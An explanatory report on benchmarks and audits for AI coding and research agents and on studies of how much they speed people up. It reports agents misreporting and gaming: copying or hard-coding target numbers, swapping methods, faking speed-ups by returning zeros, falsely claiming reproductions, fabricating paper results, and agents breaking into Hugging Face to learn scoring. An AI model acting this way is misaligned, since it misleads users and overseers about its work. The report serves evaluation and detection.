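This is much harsher than PaperBench's partial credit.

FrontierCode adds several checks to ordinary tests. It runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they should fail, since a test that passes on broken code can't detect the bug. It limits which files and how many lines the agent may change. A model judge reviews the style. Another model adapts the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, so that good solutions aren't rejected over a function name. That would have solved the pylint problem, but a mistake by this model can change the grade.

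One task in a C++ project required a new function, LOG_WARNING, for every warning the program prints. Here is a simplified version of what the maintainer wanted, followed by what Opus 4.8 usually wrote:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";

LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr     << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them. But if the maintainers later change LOG_WARNING to write to a file, Opus 4.8's version will send half of each warning to the file and the other half to the screen. The maintainer required this to be fixed before the change could be merged.

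In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 FrontierCode tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest, where GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than competing benchmarks, but they describe this figure once as covering only false positives and once as covering both false positives and false negatives. The tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but also makes the figure hard for outsiders to check.

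On the 100 hardest tasks in a later version, FrontierCode 1.1, OpenAI reports 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 53.5% for Fable 5 and 53.4% for Opus 5. OpenAI adds in a footnote that Astra had extra instructions to follow the project's conventions, avoid unrelated changes and write "clean, mergeable code". It mentions no such instructions for the other models, so the instructions may have raised Astra's relative score, though a user could give them to any agent.

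Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October. It covers 55% more repositories, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. New criteria test for thoroughness. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, partly because reviewers found cases that the merged code didn't handle. The benchmark's standard may therefore be higher than the one these projects apply.

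Version 2.0 also has 43% more blockers. Because an attempt has to satisfy every blocker, this alone would lower the scores, just as extra missing functions did in AutoExperiment. The same Opus 5.5 model scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, so scores from the two versions can't form a single trend.

At launch, Opus 5.5 led version 2.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (42.8%) and Grok 4.7 (28.6%). In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. An attempt scores zero unless it clears every blocker, and no attempt can score above 100%, so Fable 5.2 must have cleared all the blockers in at least 49.1% of its attempts. A maintainer would still have to identify and send back up to about half of its changes.

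### Much larger tasks

Reviewing style and design by hand becomes laborious as changes get larger. MirrorCode, a benchmark from 2026, avoids this review by having agents rebuild whole programs from their behaviour alone. A grader can treat the original program's output as correct and compare it with the copy's output on the same input. A task can therefore be far larger than a bug fix and still be fully checkable.

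A complete check also helps to explain why an agent stops early. A rebuilding task has a much clearer finish than the setup tasks in DeployBench, where agents often stopped too soon and reported success. If the original program has 40 commands and the copy handles 30, anyone who tries the other ten will see that the work isn't done, so an agent that stops there has either failed to check or given up. However, matching outputs don't show whether the new code is readable, and a maintainer might refuse to take over a copy even if all its outputs match.

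Some companies report that agents have made very large changes to code the companies maintain. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 carried out a migration across a codebase of 50 million lines in one day, and that a team would have needed over two months to do it by hand. The two-month figure is an estimate, since no team did the migration by hand. Migrations also tend to repeat the same kind of edit many times, which suits an agent better than a change that needs a new design. Even so, an agent that can make consistent edits across a codebase of that size is no longer limited to small repairs.

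### Terminal-Bench-Science

Scientists also write a lot of code that serves only one analysis and that no maintainer will review. Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, released in August 2026, tests agents on this kind of work. It comes from the team that made Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work at a command line. Researchers submitted 920 proposals based on their own workflows, and 70 became tasks. In one, the agent sorts 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, using satellite images and an expert's written rules. In another, it extends the chemistry library RDKit to generate molecular shapes that satisfy given distances and angles. Each task has its own program that checks the agent's results in a separate environment.

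Each model had three attempts at every task. At launch, Opus 5 led with 30.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4%. In September, OpenAI reported 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out less than two months after Sol.

Part of that jump comes from how the team chose the tasks. Reviewers rejected tasks that the newest models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved easily. The benchmark therefore contains unusually many tasks that these two models fail, and a new model of equal ability with different weaknesses would score higher. But this can't explain most of the gain, because Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored even lower than Sol, at 10.5% and 7.1%, although the team had not filtered out the tasks they solved easily.

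Published scores for the same model also differ. In October, the *Terminal-Bench-Science* page from Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's sponsors, listed 68.1% for Astra, 63.3% for Opus 5.5 and 40% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI lists 52.6% for Fable 5.1. One possible reason is that OpenAI lists each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, while Snorkel AI lists Fable 5.1 only at maximum effort.

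Snorkel AI gives Astra's score a margin of 3.2 points, calculated as if the 210 attempts were independent. The three attempts at each task tend to succeed or fail together, so the true uncertainty is larger, up to 5.6 points if all three always have the same result. Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 could therefore be chance, but its lead over the July models is too large to be chance. Astra did best on the mathematical tasks (80.4%) and worst on those from the physical and life sciences (about 59%). The 210 attempts cost $4,997 in total, or about $35 per success.

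## How to tell whether an agent really produced the result

An agent that reports the correct result for leafnet, 91.4%, may never have run the experiment. The paper gives the same number, and a file in the repository may contain it too, so a checker has to find out where the agent got it.

### How a correct number can be empty

An agent could report 91.4% in at least six ways without measuring the released network on all 2,000 test photographs:

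| Source of the number | Trace | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's text | No command printed the number | Look for the run that produced it |
| A results file in the repository | The file is older than the run | Compare file dates, or delete old results before the run |
| The training photographs | A different folder in the command or configuration | Compare the data with the paper's description |
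| Different weights | A different checkpoint name or download address | Compare the checkpoint's description with the paper |
| A constant in the code | The value, or one close to it, in a script | Search the code, then change the input and see whether the output changes |
| A smaller experiment | A short running time or too few predictions | Compare the log with the paper's settings |

A copied number is easy to catch if the trajectory is complete, because no command in it will have computed that number. When an experiment involves chance, a result that matches the paper to the last decimal place can also suggest copying, because an agent's own run will rarely match it that closely.

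Use of results files is harder to judge because agents are supposed to use what the authors released. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues let an agent use released code, data and weights but require it to compute the final number itself, because a results file could list an accuracy of 91.4% even if the network's real accuracy were 60%. An agent that openly takes its number from such a file scores at most 4 out of 10, and one that presents it as its own measurement scores 0. In the nine runs with this failure, the agent typically ran the experiment, missed the target, and then found a passing value in the repository. Some of CORE-Bench's original tasks allowed a similar shortcut.

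Searching the code for the reported number finds only the simplest cases of hard-coded results. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) describes an AI-written paper that reports a success rate of 85.5%. Its script starts from a fixed 0.85 and adds random noise, so a search for 85.5 finds nothing. Changing the input is a better test. If someone replaces leafnet's trained weights with random ones, a genuine evaluate.py will print about 10%, while a script with a hard-coded result will still print about 91%.

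PaperBench's rerun on a fresh machine doesn't catch such constants either, because the code prints them again. The judge that Starace and colleagues built grades a result from the logs and outputs, without the source code, so it could detect the constant only while grading another item.

A misleading result is most convincing when it comes from a real experiment that used the wrong method. One RECLAIM paper trains a compressed image classifier with a special update rule, and the target was 79.01% accuracy. The paper had no released code, so Muse Spark 1.2 implemented the rule from the paper's text. After two passes through the data, the classifier's accuracy was below 12% with this rule, barely better than guessing among ten classes, and 83% with a standard optimizer. The agent switched to the standard optimizer, got 89.26%, and reported a successful reproduction, although it had measured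 the kind of baseline that the paper argues against.

Another paper speeds up a language model by replacing some of its attention layers with a calculation that takes less compute. MiniMax-M2.7's faithful version wasn't fast enough, so the agent made the layers return zeros, which skips the calculation. A speed test doesn't measure whether the model still works. A checker has to compare the agent's code with the method in the paper to catch either substitution.

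### How RECLAIM audits a run

RECLAIM's auditor is a model, Claude Sonnet 5, which can open the agent's files and run short commands. Salunkhe and colleagues finalized its rubric before grading began.

The auditor starts with the target, such as SharpZO's 79.42%, and finds it in the paper to learn which data, weights and metric produced it. It then reads the agent's report, treating each claim as unverified. For each number, it looks for the command that produced it and for signs that the command really ran, such as a plausible running time and new output files. It also compares the command's settings with the paper's. For SharpZO, it would check that the agent tuned on 16 photographs per class and tested on the whole test set.

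Next, the auditor tries to refute the number. It searches the code for a hard-coded copy of it, compares file dates with the time of the run, and checks which answers the agent scored its predictions against. If the paper claims that a method beats a baseline, the auditor checks the baseline in the same way, because a weakened baseline can make the method look better than it is.

If the agent saved its predictions, the auditor can recompute the result from them. In one run on the forecasting model Toto, the agent Muse Spark 1.2 reported an error of 0.6166, compared with 0.617 in the paper. The auditor ran the paper's scoring code on the saved predictions and also got 0.6166. The auditor never repeats the experiment, and each of its commands can run for at most 60 seconds.

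Finally, the auditor scores the run and lists any violations with their severity. A separate program overrides the score with 0 if any violation is serious. The auditor raised 641 flags, and 53 runs had at least one serious violation. Not all of these runs were attempts to deceive, since an agent can also get a zero for measuring the wrong weights. An agent that runs the right experiment, misses the target and reports the miss keeps its partial credit.

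Agents can edit the log files that the auditor reads, and RECLAIM doesn't check for such edits. A second copy of the log that the agent can't change would easily fix this.

The audit also depends on a correct description of the target. DeepSeek-V4-Flash tested the released weights of CQ-DINO, a program that finds objects in photographs, and got the paper's 46.3%. The auditor found no fabrication but scored the run 4, because the target's description called for training the network, not just testing it. The agent never saw that description, and its instructions were to test released weights without retraining if the paper's main result came from those weights. The problem seems to be more with the benchmark than with the agent.

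### What agents say about their own runs

Each RECLAIM agent also had to say whether it had reproduced the result. The agents claimed 128 successes, while the audit confirmed 73 reproductions. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed too many successes (43, when the auditor confirmed 10), and DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed too few (19, when the auditor confirmed 27).

DeepSeek-V4-Flash must therefore have failed to claim at least eight of its confirmed reproductions. So at most 65 of the agents' 128 claims were correct, and at least 63 were wrong. A user who believed the agents' reports would have been misled by about half of the claims and would have discarded some good results. The models differ so much that no single correction would work for all of them.

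### How often model judges agree with people

To test whether the audit's verdicts are reliable, three people graded the 396 RECLAIM runs that had started, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. Salunkhe and colleagues report the agreement as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of runs accepted by the auditor that the human grader also accepted. Recall is the share of runs accepted by the human grader that the auditor also accepted.

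Suppose people accept 20 of 100 runs and the judge accepts 24, including 18 of those 20:

```
precision = 18 / 24 = 0.75
recall    = 18 / 20 = 0.90
F1        = 2 · 0.75 · 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82
```

The judge and the people agree on 92 of the 100 runs, and the judge's F1 score is 0.82. F1 is more informative than the agreement rate when successes are rare, because it gives no credit for runs that both the judge and the people reject. A judge that rejected every run would agree with the people on 80 runs, but its F1 score would be 0.

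RECLAIM's auditor has an F1 score of 0.82 for judging which runs are reproductions. It accepted 73 runs. If human graders accepted about as many, they and the auditor agreed on about 60, and each accepted about 13 that the other rejected. The auditor's total could be about right even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Only one person graded each run, so the study doesn't show how often two people would agree.

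PaperBench's judge, o3-mini, has an F1 score of 0.83 for its decisions on single rubric items, not whole attempts. Starace and colleagues compared these decisions with people's decisions on attempts at five papers and averaged the results across papers. A PaperBench rubric has about 400 items, so random errors partly cancel out in the final score. In RECLAIM, however, one wrong verdict turns a failure into a success or the reverse.

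The agreement scores for PaperBench and RECLAIM are almost equal, but RECLAIM's is further above chance. Random guessing gets an F1 score of 0.49 on PaperBench's test. In RECLAIM, a coin toss would get only about 0.27 if people accepted 18% of the runs, as the auditor did.

Grading a PaperBench attempt takes a person tens of hours. o3-mini does it for about $66, with an F1 score of 0.83. Using o1 instead raised the cost to $830 and the F1 score only to 0.84. Starace and colleagues left tests with deliberately deceptive submissions to later work, so these scores don't measure how well the judge would catch an agent that tried to fool it.

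Judges seem much less reliable when they see only a finished manuscript. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a study of AI-Researcher, a system that writes papers. The share of its papers rated comparable to human work ranged from 13.64% to 81.82%, depending on which model judged them.

### Requiring evidence before a run can finish

RECLAIM checks the evidence after the agent has stopped, when missing records may be impossible to recover. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, instead make the agent collect evidence as it works. Their workflow, published in July, has the agent list the paper's computational claims as targets and store five things for each:

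```
output        the figure, table or number that the agent generated
run           the command, its times, messages and result
provenance    the code, settings and seed, and the passages they follow
comparison    the output against the paper's claim, by a stated rule
coverage      where the output appears in the final report
```

The workflow also stores a hash of each important file, a short code computed from the file's contents. If a generated figure has the same hash as one from the paper, the agent copied it. An altered copy, such as a cropped figure, has a different hash, so this check misses it. If a script's hash changes after the agent records a result, someone has edited the script since. Failed and replaced runs stay in the record, so a reader can see how many attempts came before the accepted one.

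A program marks the run as complete only when evidence for every target has been accepted and the final report exists. If the agent stops early, it receives a standard message to reopen the same folder and continue, up to ten times per run.

Hans and Bilionis tested the workflow on four papers about machine learning for scientific problems, running it three times per paper without giving the agents the papers' original code. All 12 runs passed, and the agents matched all 158 targets. The target count adds little information, because a run can't pass until it has matched every target.

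In this workflow, the agent also chooses the targets and writes the rules for deciding whether it has met them, so it could pass after leaving out part of a difficult claim or setting a generous rule. Runs on the same paper differed in how they divided it into targets and in how closely their numbers matched the published ones. RECLAIM fixes both the target and the margin beforehand, so a success there is stronger evidence that the agent reproduced the paper's main result. The workflow does, however, let a person see exactly what each claim of success is based on.

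### Invented results in AI-written papers

Chen and colleagues applied similar checks to papers that AI systems had written. For each of 144 papers with code, a coding agent listed every reported number and figure. It compared each with the code and any saved logs, and ran the experiment if those weren't enough. Of these 6,978 claims, the agent verified 50.0%, could not check 28.8%, and classed 21.2% as fabricated.

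A claim counts as "fabricated" here if it doesn't match the paper's code, data or results, even by mistake. Most fabricated claims described an experiment that differed from the code. In 44.6% of those, the code replaced part of the experiment with fixed or simulated values, but in 24.0% it only had a wrong formula. When the reported number was wrong, it contradicted a saved log or other stored output 85.9% of the time. A reader could catch most of those errors by comparing the paper with its saved output, without running any code.

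The fabrication rate was 0.4% for FARS, an automated research system from 2026, and 53.6% for rejected submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author. Of the conference's accepted papers, 59.3% contained at least one fabrication. The AI reviewers missed over 85% of the fabrications in the conference papers, largely because they analysed the text and not the code.

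To test the method, Chen and colleagues had people check the fabrications that two coding agents reported in the same 30 papers. The checkers confirmed 142 of Claude Code's 144 reports (98.6%) and 270 of Codex's 337 (80.1%). The team chose Claude Code because so few of its reports were false. But if both agents divided the papers into claims in roughly the same way, Claude Code missed at least 128 of the confirmed fabrications that Codex found. The 21.2% figure is therefore probably too low.

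### What to publish about a run

Checking an agent's result later requires records of the run, which most researchers don't release. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems and found that 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes a standard package to publish with every agent score. It contains the full record of each run, the rule used to calculate the score from those records, and a list of everything the rule left out. If privacy or licensing prevents researchers from releasing some material, they explain in the package what is missing and why.

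Without the list of omissions, readers may not know that researchers left out failed runs. An agent that solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 40, and crashes on 20 has a success rate of 40% if the crashes count as failures and 50% if the researchers drop them. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular repositories for training and testing agents, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score.

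Regrading saved outputs under different rules can change the pass rate. On MLE-bench, the same outputs had a pass rate of 34.2% under one definition and 13.3% under another. With full records, readers can apply the definition they care about or investigate a question the original researchers didn't ask. In one published safety test, Masters and colleagues found that 20.6% of the responses rated safe also included a forbidden tool call.

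For leafnet, a useful package would include the agent's trajectory, the 2,000 predictions and the script that scored them. Anyone could then recompute the 91.4% figure in seconds, without a graphics card.

### Results that come from memory

Contamination is harder to detect because a run may show no sign of it. If a model has memorized leafnet's 91.4% and reports it without running anything, an audit will find that no command produced the number. But if the model has memorized how someone fixed leafnet's code, it will apply the fix and run a real experiment. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that RECLAIM would count this as a reproduction. This doesn't matter to a user who needs only this one result, but in a benchmark it makes the agent look better than it would be on a paper it has never seen.

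The before-and-after comparison that Alizadeh and colleagues used to test for memorised papers needs a lot of papers. If the true success rates on older and newer papers are p₁ and p₂, and d is the difference between them, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about this many papers in each group:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / d²
```

For a drop from 50% to 40%, n is 384. Alizadeh and colleagues and Kohler and colleagues both used far smaller samples. Tests this small can reveal heavy reliance on memory but can easily miss a modest effect.

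Scores may also drop because newer papers are harder. Testing two models with different training cutoffs would help separate the explanations. Both models' scores should fall from the same date if the papers became harder, but after each model's own cutoff if the models were relying on memory.

For a single paper, a small change to the experiment may be enough to reveal a copied result. If someone removes 500 of leafnet's test photographs, the correct accuracy might become 91.8%, and an agent that still answers 91.4% is probably repeating the published number. This check doesn't detect code the agent has remembered, because that code would give the right answer on the new set too.

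An agent with internet access can also look up answers during the test. RECLAIM's auditor counts using the benchmark's answer key as a violation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation went further and broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation (August 2026) found that they seemed to do this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

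## How much faster people work with these agents

A benchmark measures how often an agent gets a task right. It doesn't measure how much time the agent saves, because a person still has to describe the task, wait, check the result and repair any mistakes. If p is the share of tasks the agent gets right, the average time per task is roughly:

```
time with the agent = specify + wait + check + (1 − p) · repair
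```

Suppose a researcher needs 60 minutes to fix leafnet's data loader by hand. With an agent, she spends 5 minutes describing the fault, waits 10 minutes and checks the result for 15. The agent's fix is right 80% of the time, and when it is wrong she does the whole job herself. Her average is 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 42 minutes, so she works about 1.4 times as fast. Even a perfect agent would only double her speed, because describing, waiting and checking would still take 30 minutes. If checking took 45 minutes instead of 15, her average would be 72 minutes, and the agent would slow her down.

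A benchmark gives only p, and a user's tasks may be harder than the benchmark's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities. To measure uplift, which is how much an agent changes a person's speed or success, researchers have to compare people who have the agent with people who don't.

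### Reproducing papers with and without an agent

Nadgir and colleagues studied this by having five evaluators try to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers. All five had a master's degree in data science and experience with such work, and none had read more than the papers' abstracts beforehand. Ten were award-winning machine learning papers, and ten were social science papers from a database kept by the Institute for Replication.

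Each evaluator worked on five papers with the agent and five without it, in a random order. Two or three evaluators attempted each paper, for a total of 50 sessions. The agent was GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, at its highest reasoning effort. It ran commands without asking for permission, but had instructions to stop and consult the evaluator after two or three failed attempts at the same error. In the manual sessions, evaluators could search the web but not use generative AI, and they had to switch off Google's AI summaries. Each session could last up to three hours.

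Some papers take longer than others, and some people work faster. The team therefore estimated the agent's effect with a regression that includes a separate term for each paper and each evaluator:

```
log(duration) = α + β · manual + paper + evaluator + error
```

The variable "manual" is 1 for a session without the agent and 0 for a session with it. The estimate of β is 0.7485, and e^0.7485 is 2.11, so sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The standard error of 0.092 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 2.75. The agent very probably saved time, but how much is uncertain.

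The true ratio may be higher than 2.11. Five of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit, and none of the sessions with the agent did. The regression counts those five as exactly three hours, although they would have taken longer.

The durations also include time the evaluators spent waiting for the agent. In 19 of 25 sessions, the agent needed no help once the evaluator had started it. A researcher who did other work in the meantime would save much more than half of her own time.

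In the other six sessions, the help ranged from a small hint to a complete change of direction. One agent ran the code on the wrong sample of the data until the evaluator told it to look up the right one in the paper. Another wasted a lot of time on a wrong approach, then stopped to suggest an alternative, which worked once the evaluator approved it.

Agents also coped fairly well with obstacles that stopped people. In 39 cases, an agent and a person met the same kind of obstacle on the same paper. The agent recovered better in 11, the person recovered better in six, and they tied in 22. The evaluators found the agent useful for setting up the environment in all 25 sessions and for debugging in 14.

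The study's evaluators were also among its authors, so they may have wanted the agent to do well. Five people and 20 papers are too few to show whether the gain differs between fields. The papers were also favourable cases, since each had public code and data and seemed to need less than 45 minutes of computing.

The main weakness is that the team could not confirm whether the results were correct. The regression uses a session's duration whether or not its result matched the published number. The 2.11 therefore measures how much faster people finished, which may differ from how much faster they got a correct result.

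### METR's 2025 trial

A year earlier, METR had found that AI tools made developers slower (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They defined each task before the coin flip, so they could not appear more productive with AI by splitting the same work into more tasks.

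Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics had predicted savings of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts for individual tasks had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how AI affected the time they took. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken less effort for less time, but the evidence for this is unclear.

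Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. Reviewing and cleaning up that output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they often spent time reading code that they then threw away.

This was a careful trial, but the models it used are now very old, so it is poor evidence of how agents affect developers' speed in late 2026.

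### The attempt to repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The table compares both trials with the reproduction study:

| People | AI tools | Time with AI, relative to without | Confidence interval |
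|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | Newer tools, including agents | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | Newer tools, including agents | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |
| 5 evaluators, reproducing papers | Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | 53% less | 38% to 64% less |

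The second trial suggests a gain, but both of its intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have saved the most time, so the real gain was probably larger.

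METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tasks without AI. Agents made task times harder to measure too, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

### What people report

Surveys avoid these problems because nobody has to give up AI, but they measure only how much faster people believe they work. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI.

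METR also asked how much more valuable the respondents' work had become, because speed can exaggerate the benefit. Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to build an interactive dashboard of leafnet's errors that would have taken a person a day. If nobody would have spent a day on the dashboard, the speed-up adds little value. The median respondent said their work had become 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded.

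Even these answers are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial.

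The respondents also estimated that in March 2025, during the months when the first trial measured a slowdown, AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. They were different people with different tasks, so they could have been right. But the first trial is the only study METR knows of that compared the gains people thought they had made with their actual gains, using the same measure for both. Nobody has repeated that comparison with current agents, so we don't know whether people still overestimate their gains by 40 percentage points.

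### More code and more review

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft in early 2026, when the company introduced Claude Code and a similar tool, Copilot CLI. Engineers who adopted either tool merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. They already had AI in their code editors, so this figure measures only the added effect of an agent. The estimate is less certain than one from a randomised trial because the engineers chose whether to adopt the tools.

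An agent can also move the work of checking code from the person who writes it to the person who reviews it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A study that timed only the person writing the code would miss this extra work. For the same reason, nobody can calculate a whole laboratory's speed-up by averaging those of its employees.

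Results depend so much on the choice of measure that they are hard to combine across studies. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used five.

### Why the results differ

The reproduction study and METR's first trial differ in the models, in how well people knew the code, and in the type of task. Any of these could explain why one found a large gain and the other a loss.

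METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, tests the effect of newer models most directly. It randomly assigned people to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group without AI, so it doesn't measure the total gain from using AI. But if two models from the same year can differ by this much, the change since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could plausibly turn a slowdown into a speed-up.

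The results of the ten developers who took part in both METR trials fit this explanation. They were slower with AI in the first trial and faster with it in the second. The change is larger than chance would usually produce, but the six developers who did not return might have had different results, and the ten chose which tasks to submit.

Some evidence points the other way. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most of its users in Claude Code went back to Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about a study by Yining Hua of Harvard, reports that these developers merged work at nearly the same rate as before. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's pilot. Anyone can immediately measure the running time of the pilot's script, while merged work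 also depends on how quickly other people review it.

The evidence on familiarity is weaker. In the first trial, Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best. Someone who has worked on a project for five years rarely needs help finding the right file, and knows many rules that aren't written anywhere the AI can read. The evaluators in the reproduction study knew nothing about the code, so an agent that quickly read the README and found the main script saved them a lot of work. But the first trial didn't randomly assign developers to familiar or unfamiliar tasks, and it was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

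Large, mature projects may also be harder for AI. The second trial added smaller and newer projects, but its new developers gained only 4%, less than the returning developers. This is weak evidence against project size as the main explanation, because the intervals are wide.

Researchers have tested only indirectly whether the speed-up depends on the type of task. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help a lot. The developers could therefore partly predict which tasks would benefit, although many had kept the most promising tasks out of the trial.

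None of these studies compares rerunning a paper with maintaining software, but a rerun is easier to check. The user can quickly compare the agent's result with the published number, although this check is imperfect. A change to a large project has no such number, so someone has to read the code.

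## Where engineering ends and open-ended research begins

A user who reruns leafnet can compare the result with 91.4%. If a researcher instead asks whether the network recognises the leaves themselves or the backgrounds of the photographs, the agent has to design an experiment, choose evidence that would convince a sceptic, and decide when to stop or start again. Research is open-ended when it has no fixed metric and the researcher has to make these choices. It also has no answer key, so someone has to judge the finished work.

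### What an accepted paper shows

One way to judge an agent's research is to send its paper to the referees who review human work. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes an idea, runs a tree search over experiments and writes up the results. The team submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

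The team picked three of the system's roughly 40 ideas, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript for each, so the acceptance shows that the system could produce a passable workshop paper, but not how often it does. Workshops also accept 60 to 80% of submissions, compared with 20 to 30% at leading conferences. The team judged that none of the three papers met the conference standard.

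The team checked the accepted paper's code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, which makes the reported accuracies unreliable. The team's summary of the referees' comments doesn't mention this problem. Referees are also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

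*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that write papers, most of them running on old models such as GPT-4o. The systems worked from descriptions of eight award-winning papers. AI reviewers accepted ten of the 37 manuscripts that were long enough to review, but none from AI Scientist-v2. Human researchers then reviewed those ten, and 59% of their reviews flagged fabricated or unsupported claims.

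The human reviewers probably missed some fabrications too. CycleResearcher, one of the systems, runs no experiments, so any experimental result it reports as its own is invented. But only 33% of the reviews of its papers flagged invented results, the lowest rate among the four systems with accepted papers. Two of the eight source papers argue a position and need no experiments, which may partly explain the low rate.

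Newer agents can complete whole studies much more reliably. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) told GPT-6.1 Sol to look for societal problems it could study with open data, and let it choose the question. All five runs produced a complete paper without research advice from a person. Another model, Opus 5.5, reran each draft's analysis and reproduced the numbers, but often objected to the interpretation. In a study of wetlands, shuffled satellite data changed the result about as much as the real data did, yet the abstract presented the change as a gain. The agent withdrew the claim after the review.

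Two other AI reviewers rated the five final papers at or near workshop level and gave them low marks for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the paper's main answer partly predictable from its design. No human expert graded the papers, so the study is stronger evidence that an agent can finish a project than that it can choose a worthwhile one.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues (August 2026) tested an agent using what they call a shadow evaluation. The agent gets the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so it can't find the results online or remember them from training. The researchers who wrote the paper, and who have already spent months on the question, then review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

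The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper examines whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits separately. The other paper concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data without being retrained for each table. TabPFN's accuracy can fall unnoticed when new data differs from the examples it has seen. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when changes in the data are harmless.

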